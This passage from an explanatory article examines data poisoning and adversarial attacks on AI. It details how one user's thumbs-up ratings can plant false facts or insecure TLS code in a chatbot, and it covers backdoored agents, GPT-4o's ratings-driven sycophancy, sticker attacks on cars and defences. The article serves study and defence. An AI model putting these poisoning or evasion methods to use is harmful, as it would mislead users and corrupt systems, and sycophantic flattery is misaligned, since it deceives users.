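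Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to run the attacker's command, so an owner can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, limit its permissions and require a person to approve risky commands. These measures would be less effective against an agent that writes programs with subtle security flaws, since each flaw could look like an ordinary mistake. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether web text could plant that behaviour.

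## A chatbot taught false facts through user ratings

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and abusive messages. According to Fortune (2016), the company had promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Fortune suspected that part of the problem was that Tay was designed to repeat users' statements. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that users got some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words, but that Tay composed others itself. Microsoft said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability, which it did not describe. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, lists the case as poisoning of Tay's training data. That may be right, but Microsoft did not disclose whether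 the conversations had changed Tay's parameters. The messages that users hadn't dictated could also have come from what Tay learned before its release.

Chatbot companies now deliberately collect feedback from users through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the chatbot's answers. If a company trains on these ratings, outsiders can use them to influence post-training.

### How ratings change a model

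Preference tuning is the part of post-training that trains a model on judgements about which answers are good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the basic loop, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the classic version, in which human workers rank answers and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The chatbot then trains on the second model's scores. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that in the simplest form of this training, the gradient is the same as in ordinary next-word training, except that each answer is weighted by its reward. Some newer methods leave out the second model and train the chatbot directly on the human judgements.

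In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025), from MIT and IBM Research, tested whether an attacker could harm such a system with hundreds of ratings from one account. They list three reasons why people had thought such ratings would be harmless: other users' ratings should outweigh a single user's, earlier research suggested that preference tuning mostly changes tone and style instead of factual knowledge, and users can rate only what the model has written.

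They mainly used a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which works with single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For an answer y to a prompt x, its loss is

1 − σ(f · β · [ln(p(y|x) / p₀(y|x)) − z₀])

Here σ is the logistic function from the comment filter, and f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The model being trained gives the answer probability p, and the original model gave it p₀. The term z₀ measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have drifted overall, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds. Training lowers the loss by making the answer more likely than it was originally after a thumbs-up, and less likely after a thumbs-down.

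### An attacker who controls only the prompt and the rating

Suppose an attacker wants to teach a chatbot that the wag, an animal Hilel and colleagues invented, lives in the African jungle. The attacker can't add a sentence about wags to the training data, but can write a prompt that makes the model output either that sentence or an ordinary answer at random. The attacker gives the false sentence a thumbs-up if it appears, and can give the ordinary answer a thumbs-down.

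The attacker wants the false answer to appear later, when other people ask an ordinary question about wags. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters to respond to that question and to the attacker's prompt. A stronger version of the attack adds the ordinary question to the attacker's prompt, which makes the two more alike.

The attack requires a user account but not inside access or outdated software. Training on the dishonest ratings teaches the chatbot false facts, even if no employee reads or believes the ratings.

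### Why the model has to waver

If the attacker ordered the model to write the false sentence, there would be plenty of false answers to reward, but the rewards would teach the model almost nothing because it was already going to give that answer.

A model with only two possible answers shows the difference. It gives each answer a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the false answer has probability p, then

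∂ ln p / ∂(score of the false answer) = 1 − p

A thumbs-up therefore raises the false answer's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the true answer's score by the same amount. The comment filter's gradient followed the same rule. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1.

| Probability of the false answer before | Push from one thumbs-up | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 73% |
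| 90% | 0.10 | 91.7% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.02% |

At the start of training, KTO multiplies all these updates by the same small factor, so their relative sizes don't change. A thumbs-up for a response the model had a 50% chance of giving has 50 times the effect of a thumbs-up for one it had a 99% chance of giving.

By this rule, a false answer with a probability of 1% would get an even stronger push, of 0.99, but the attacker would have to ask about 100 times to see it once. The average push per question is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5. At that point, a thumbs-down on the true answer pushes the chatbot toward the false one as hard as a thumbs-up on the false answer does, so the attacker can use every answer.

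### Results with 2,000 ratings

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a free model with 7 billion parameters. The main experiments used 2,000 ratings, 10% of them poisoned. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public collection that stood in for ordinary users' ratings.

They then gave the model pairs of statements, one false and the other either from an unpoisoned model or otherwise accurate, and checked which statement it assigned a higher probability. The table shows how often it was the false one.

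| What the attacker taught | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal, without the ordinary question in the prompt | 5% | 51% |
| An invented animal, with the ordinary question in the prompt | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% |

The false financial news included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index and an emergency rise in US interest rates. Even before the attack, the model preferred the false headlines about a third of the time, which Hilel and colleagues attribute to its small size. An attacker who could also write the answers in the training data got the model to choose the invented animal 97% of the time. The attack was weaker when the attacker could only rate the model's own answers, but it was still effective.

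The team also taught the model to write insecure code. The code in the poisoned answers switched off the check that a program is really connected to the website it asked for, which would let someone in between read or change the traffic. After the attack, this flaw appeared in 60% of answers where the model wrote the code itself. In an earlier multiple-choice test, with 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time, compared with at most 3% before.

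An owner might not notice any of this from standard tests. The model's score on a short general-knowledge exam stayed at about 60%, however much poison the training data contained.

### Do other users' ratings drown out the attacker?

At a poison rate of 10%, an attacker would have to supply 100,000 of every million ratings. Hilel and colleagues therefore varied the numbers of poisoned and clean ratings separately, with 240 training runs for each combination. With 250 to 1,000 poisoned ratings, the false news generally won 75–87% of the time.

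Even with 10,000 clean ratings, the false fact won 73% of the time. The revised paper reports this result for 100 poisoned ratings, about 1% of the total. The first version reports it for 1,000, about 9%, which would make the attack much less practical against a large service. Either way, clean ratings had a limited effect, which fits the finding that backdoors planted in pretraining depend more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

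The clean ratings were easy to overcome, though, because they concerned subjects unrelated to the false story about the Federal Reserve, and Zephyr had already been trained on the same collection. On a real service, some users would ask about the Federal Reserve and reward accurate answers. A mathematical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also gives some reason for doubt. It shows that an attacker who adds new preferences to existing data may need a large number of them.

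### From multiple choice to open answers

Most of the results come from multiple-choice tests, which are easier for the attacker than ordinary conversation because a false statement only has to become more probable than one particular alternative. Suppose training raises the false statement's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, while the true statement stays at one in a hundred thousand. The model would choose the false statement on a multiple-choice test, but a user who asked an open-ended question would see it only once in ten thousand answers.

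The invented facts rarely surfaced when Hilel and colleagues asked open questions. Even when half the training data was poisoned, they appeared in only 16% of answers. To judge whether an answer was poisoned, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o, score it for repeating the false claims (70% of the total) and for subtler influence (30%). An answer needed a combined score of at least 0.4, so subtler influence alone was not enough. For these tests, the team had to use smaller training steps and go through the data three times, because the model could otherwise collapse.

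*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap in a separate experiment. It trained models on pairs of answers, 10% of them poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, the models preferred the poisoned answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs. This preference only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts, even though the attacker in this test had chosen the wording of the training answers.

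The insecure code is the main exception. Code that contacts a website already has a place for the dangerous setting, so the model only had to change one detail of an answer it would have written anyway, whereas mentioning the wag meant adding a whole claim it would otherwise never make. This may explain the difference, but one type of security flaw is not enough to test the idea.

### How much depends on the training method

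Hilel and colleagues repeated their basic experiments using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), with the same model, data and share of poison. DPO is a common method that trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The effects were much smaller, at 11% and 5%, so the attack may depend heavily on how a company uses its ratings, which outsiders usually don't know.

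The rating logs were also simulated. A program assembled the prompts and answers and assigned each thumbs-up or thumbs-down by a fixed rule. Hilel and colleagues did not test the attack by rating answers on a live chatbot and waiting for the company to train on them. They acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings, and they contacted major providers about the weakness. Hundreds of similar prompts asking for a random choice between two statements might be fairly easy to spot, although an attacker could vary the wording.

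All the trained models were open models with 7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. The first version of the paper covers two invented animals, four news stories and one security flaw. The results are good evidence that ratings can change more than a model's style, but much weaker evidence that one user could plant a fact in a commercial chatbot.

### When ordinary ratings helped change ChatGPT

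On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

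The ratings were only one possible cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and it did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes. Still, the episode confirms that a company trained a widely used chatbot on ordinary users' ratings, and it suggests that those ratings can shift its behaviour even without an attacker.

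OpenAI's checks before the release are also relevant to poisoning. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied partly on a trial in which a small number of users seemed to like the new version. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a problem caused by rewarding what users liked.

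A thumbs-up also doesn't necessarily mean that an answer was the best one available. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined ratings of conversations with Claude, notes that the ratings applied to whole conversations and that it had no record of how users would have rated different answers.

Planting a specific false fact is harder for an attacker than making ChatGPT more sycophantic was for its users. Many people independently rewarded agreeable answers on all kinds of subjects, but few would independently reward the same false story about the Federal Reserve.

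### Defences against false preferences

In theory, an owner could look for a training method that gives raters no reason to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if no rater can get a model closer to their own wishes by misreporting them. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), standard preference tuning fails this test when raters can adjust how often they choose each answer, but approaches a strategyproof voting rule when they can only change which answer they favour. That result assumes a simplified version of training, so it does not show that an ordinary rating button is safe.

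A more practical defence limits the damage that false labels can do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some of the training pairs. In a simple model, let v be the difference between the numerical features of the two answers, and let σ(z) be the model's probability for the labelled preference. The gradients before and after the swap are

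g = β(σ(z) − 1)v

g_swapped = βσ(z)v

Subtracting one from the other leaves βv, which doesn't depend on the model's current parameters, so the owner can calculate before training how large an effect each pair would have if its label were false. The defence removes or down-weights the K pairs with the largest potential effects, without trying to identify which labels the attacker changed.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs, with 30% of the labels swapped. They measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker swapped the most influential pairs, removing those pairs reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose swaps to steer the model towards a particular result, removing pairs reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. In that second comparison, the defended and undefended models both used a penalty for moving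 far from the starting parameters.

The owner must guess an upper limit for the number of false labels. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the owner discards useful data. With few false labels, the defence can do more harm than the attack. The guarantee also covers only simple models and swapped labels, while the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* adds new ratings. Another robust training method, *TPO* (2026), was also tested on swapped labels, at rates of 10–40%, which is probably far more than someone with a single account on a large service would supply.

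Owners can also assess the people who rate answers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each person's reliability and uses it to decide which preferences to trust. However, the method was designed for people who judge inconsistently, and an attacker could appear reliable by rating most answers honestly.

Some ideas for defenses come from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users rate fact-checking notes. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how coordinated accounts can manipulate it and considers two countermeasures. One is to look for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together. The other is to recalculate a note's score using only ratings the system requested, so attackers can't simply choose which notes to influence. A chatbot company could similarly train only on ratings it requested for randomly selected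 answers. An attacker would then need many more conversations to get the same number of ratings into training, but could still write the prompts.

Some training does not need people's preferences. A computer can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves no outside preference labels to poison, although an attacker may still corrupt the training if untrusted computers produce the answers used for it. This method works only where a rule can check the answer. A program that passes its tests may still contain the security flaw from *LLM Hypnosis*, and companies often want users' opinions because no rule can decide which answer is more helpful.

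## What attackers do outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out most of the attacks described so far to find out whether they would work. Criminals and competitors want something from the system and will use the easiest way to get it. A few attacks involved real attackers, such as the spammers who sent Gmail false "not spam" reports and the companies that used Claude's answers to copy it. Some security specialists expect such cases to remain the exception.

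### Breaking into the computer instead

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier predicts that most attackers will get in through ordinary insecure software. One of the essay's examples is a 3D-printed turtle that a model recognised as a gun from any angle. Someone who hacked into that system could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", which would be far easier than making the turtle and would work even on a model that no altered object could fool. Schneier also argues that stealing a model from the computer that stores it is easier than reconstructing it from its answers.

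The essay compares this with cryptography. Academics have found weaknesses in many ciphers, but intruders rarely use them because the software and networks around a cipher are much easier to attack. The comparison is limited, because attackers bypass good ciphers that are very hard to break, and Schneier concedes that machine learning is nowhere near as sound. Models are easy to attack, and researchers regularly break new defences. Attacking a model is also safer than hacking a network, because the attacker uses the system as it was built to be used.

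The easier route also depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to steal a model's parameters has good reason to break into the computer that holds them, but a spammer would find it much easier to reword a message than to break into the mail provider.

Some evidence suggests that intruders are interested in the surrounding software. Trend Micro, a security company, reports that attackers increasingly target the infrastructure that supports AI, and it found exploitable vulnerabilities in 1,453 AI models in online registries. But the company sells protection against such attacks, and its count doesn't show how many of those models were attacked.

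### What phishers did to a commercial detector

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched a security company's logs for adversarial examples. The company's product uses several image classifiers to recognise web pages that imitate well-known firms to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 that it could not confidently classify to human analysts. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial. The others were hard to classify for ordinary reasons, such as an unfamiliar logo.

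The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often several at once. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it or other parts of the page on 20. Some pages had no logo, and one had "Passwrd" in place of "Password". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

None of this suggested that the attacker had computed gradients, but the researchers could not rule it out without asking the attacker. In a 2023 poster, Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

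The search also covered only pages that made the detector uncertain, so the 9,174 would not include any phishing page that the detector confidently judged to be legitimate. Attacks that follow the gradient often cause such confident errors. Lohn's classifier, for example, was 99.9% sure that a university building was a triceratops.

Real systems also make the laboratory methods harder to use. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of checks. The first three check whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account has legitimate access and whether it behaves like a spammer's. Only the last examines what the post contains. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and posting the same thing twice may get two different responses. These responses would be much less useful for training a surrogate than the clean labels Papernot and colleagues got from Amazon and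 Google.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page. The winners used only 320 queries, but two people had worked on the problem for 42 days. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Research papers often judge an attack by how few queries it needs, which would rank the winners' attack first, but a criminal would probably prefer the one that took 12 days.

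*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, so it doesn't add independent evidence. It does give good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare. Outsiders normally have neither the detector's parameters nor a way to query it, and they can't freely change the features of network traffic because the features depend on one another.

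An attacker can also exploit what a model has learned without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the version that works best against the detector, and repeats the process.

The blurred logos are too. The phishers needed neither inside knowledge of the detector nor outdated software to use them. Phishing does rely on deceiving whoever opens the page, but the detector missed these pages before anyone had fallen for them. The phishing evidence is therefore a stronger argument against the importance of the mathematics than against the claim that attackers can manage without the three ordinary routes.

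### Attackers who don't need invisible changes

Most research on adversarial examples limits the attacker to small changes. For *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Goodfellow, who had helped devise the fast gradient sign method four years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

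Real attackers usually have more freedom than one who must start from a given picture and change each pixel by at most 8/255. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to fool the copyright filter, but can crop the picture because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Neither takes any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in any light and from any angle. Carmakers already have to prepare for missing signs, because the wind sometimes blows them over.

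This is more a criticism of the defences, which mostly guard against small changes, than of the attacks. Gilmer and colleagues also accept that subtlety can help, since the attacker can deny having done anything and may be able to use the attack for longer. The police would soon hear about a sign lying on the ground, but a sticker that looks like a smudge might stay on a sign for months.

### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

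In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested whether an enemy could hide a vehicle from US military systems.

The first test was digital and used CIFAR-10 pictures and a simple classifier that was right 73% of the time. An attacker who knew the classifier's parameters could reduce its accuracy to 8%. One who knew neither its design nor its training data, and had to build a surrogate, could do nearly as much damage, reducing accuracy to 18%.

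Researchers designed patterns with full knowledge of three detection models, and in digital tests the patterns reduced detection to nearly zero. They then attached printed versions to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The printed patterns disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. At the distances from which military aircraft film, an attacker might need patterns the size of football fields.

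Even a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames might not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the system would still recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. This assumes that the pattern's failures are spread evenly through the video. But neighbouring frames look alike, so the system might miss the vehicle for much longer and then recognise it several times in a row.

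The team also compared an adversarial audio attack with cruder ones. The target was a system that identifies people by their voices, tested on Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% reduced accuracy significantly, and listeners could not hear the difference. The comparison puts the adversarial noise at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers had designed it for a different kind of model, one that turns speech into text. They also mention a newer attack that works without knowledge of the model and succeeded in 70–100% of tests through loudspeakers, although such tests usually take place in quiet rooms.

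RAND concluded that adversarial attacks that hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic work implies. The study did not test decoys meant to make a system report vehicles that aren't there.

### Stickers on road signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes what is probably the best-known physical test. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the target model gave the sign the wrong label they wanted in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car.

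The target was a classifier, which labels a picture that someone has already chosen, but a car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a street scene. One reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), gives its result in its title.

Two tests in 2019 used real cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system under real driving conditions, although the researchers did not know its parameters. Tencent's Keen Security Lab used three small stickers on the road to make a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the oncoming lane. The lab had also broken into the car's Autopilot computer to study how it worked, so it knew more about the system than an outsider would.

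In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test. They drove four recent car models from popular brands towards stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying stickers meant to hide the signs from the car. They used three published attacks, including the one from the 2017 stop sign test, and built each on two surrogates. Because not every car recognised both signs, this left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate.

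| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models in the original paper | Success on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (the 2017 stickers) | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

The team tried each combination three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which were against the stop sign in the same car model.

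One likely reason for the low average is that the cars remember signs. In three of the four models, a sign that the researchers showed for one second and then hid for a minute still appeared on the display when the car reached the spot. A sticker that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If an attack has a chance p of success at each of n independent moments, its chances of hiding a real sign and of creating a false one are

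hide = pⁿ

create = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system remembers every sign it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign must succeed at every moment. With a 90% chance at each of ten moments, the attacker hides the sign 35% of the time. With a 50% chance, the attacker hides a real sign about once in a thousand tries but makes a false one appear 99.9% of the time, because the system has to detect the false sign only once. Some attacks with published success rates of about 50–90% fell to 6.6% or less after accounting for this memory, even if the attacker knew the model's parameters.

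Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all the attacks also failed on the one car that did not remember signs, and the car they fooled did remember them. The surrogates may have been too different from most of the commercial systems.

The average of 6.7% may make the attacks look less dangerous than they are. An attacker can rent the same model of car, try different stickers and use the ones that work. The team also didn't try to make the commercial cars detect false signs, which their formulas suggest would be easier. On the other hand, the tests took place in sunshine at 5 mph, and success meant only that the car didn't display the sign, which a driver looking at the road would still have seen.

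### Artists, saboteurs and propagandists

Some people poison training data openly. *Nightshade* (2023) describes a tool that lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. An altered picture of a dog might still look like a dog to people but resemble a cat to an image generator. A generator that learns from enough of these pictures will start to draw cats when users ask for dogs. *Nightshade* reports that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt one subject in a version of Stable Diffusion. So few can be enough because even a huge dataset contains few pictures of most subjects, much as rare words were easy to poison in SpamBayes.

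The tool affects a model through training, but its creators measured that effect in models they had trained themselves, so their results don't show that it has damaged a commercial image generator. They said they hoped it would encourage companies to license their training data.

In 2025 another team introduced LightShed, a program that reportedly recognised pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed estimates the pattern Nightshade added and subtracts it from the picture. A company could use LightShed to clean poisoned pictures or to discard them. If it discarded them, artists who only wanted to keep their work out of training would still succeed.

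Poison Fountain has a broader target. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that the project wants to damage it. According to Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, the project started in January 2026 and gives website owners links to poisoned data that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. The data is code with logic errors and other bugs. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but the method doesn't depend on inside access.

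Poison Fountain is meant to work through training, but Landymore reports no measured effect and notes that companies may be able to filter out the data. The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor does little to show that the project could succeed, because its aim is to make models worse in general. By Halder and colleagues' reasoning, general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data, and the web already contains an enormous amount of working code, so the project would need a great many websites. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also warns of collateral damage.

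The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news and propaganda in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but published millions of articles in 2024, which led some researchers to conclude that the articles were meant for chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time when asked about them. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5% of answers and references to the network in 8%. Most of the references were in answers about subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered.

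Several chatbots linked to the network's articles, which suggests they found the articles through live web search. In that case, the articles changed the model's input, not its parameters, and the company running the chatbot could stop the effect by blocking the websites. Some of the articles may also have entered the training data, but neither study shows that they did. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off and compare models trained with and without the articles.

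### Incidents and demonstrations in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue includes both attacks seen in use and tests by researchers. The attack on Kaspersky's antivirus product was a test. PromptRiskDB, which copies the catalogue, says that an adversary "could" use the altered malware in practice. Researchers were also behind the Proofpoint case.

By contrast, PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* is labelled an "Incident". VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see whether different antivirus products flag it. The site shares the files with security companies, which may use them to train their models. The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one type of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Someone had uploaded many samples of it in a short time.

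According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, all the samples had the same creation time. The uploader had used a program called metame to produce variants of one file. Many of the variants could not run and so were harmless, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as the ransomware, according to the catalogue entry *added VirusTotal case-study*.

The uploader needed no inside access or outdated software, since strangers can submit files to the site. The case is good evidence that someone put misleading data into a shared source, but the effect on any model is less clear. According to the entry, the variants poisoned the data behind the classifications, but a model that had never trained on them might also have confused them with the ransomware, because they came from the same file. Nobody identified the uploader, who may have been attacking the antivirus companies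 or just trying out metame.

Trend Micro has also contributed a case to ATLAS that it describes as a real-world poisoning attack on a model in a cloud container. If the attacker got in through the container, the case supports Schneier, because the container is part of the software surrounding the model.

Known incidents are rare elsewhere too. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

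### How much do few known cases prove?

People who take poisoning seriously reply that we would rarely hear about it. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents, for example, looked normal on ordinary tests. The VirusTotal case came to light only because someone had uploaded so many samples at once. Breach statistics such as Verizon's would miss many of these attacks.

If each poisoning attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of 20 attacks had become public. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

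The lack of known cases isn't evidence that hidden attacks are common, because we would also know of no cases if nobody had tried. We would need some other reason to think hidden attacks exist, such as a cheap method and someone who would profit from it. The experiments suggest that some methods are cheap, but they provide much less evidence about profit, since an attacker can't earn much by making a chatbot write gibberish.

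Secrecy also explains the lack of known cases better for some attacks than for others. A backdoor can stay hidden until someone uses it, but an attacker who uses it to run programs on other people's computers risks leaving traces that an investigator could follow. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for the lack of known dictionary attacks on spam filters, because the victims would notice missing mail.
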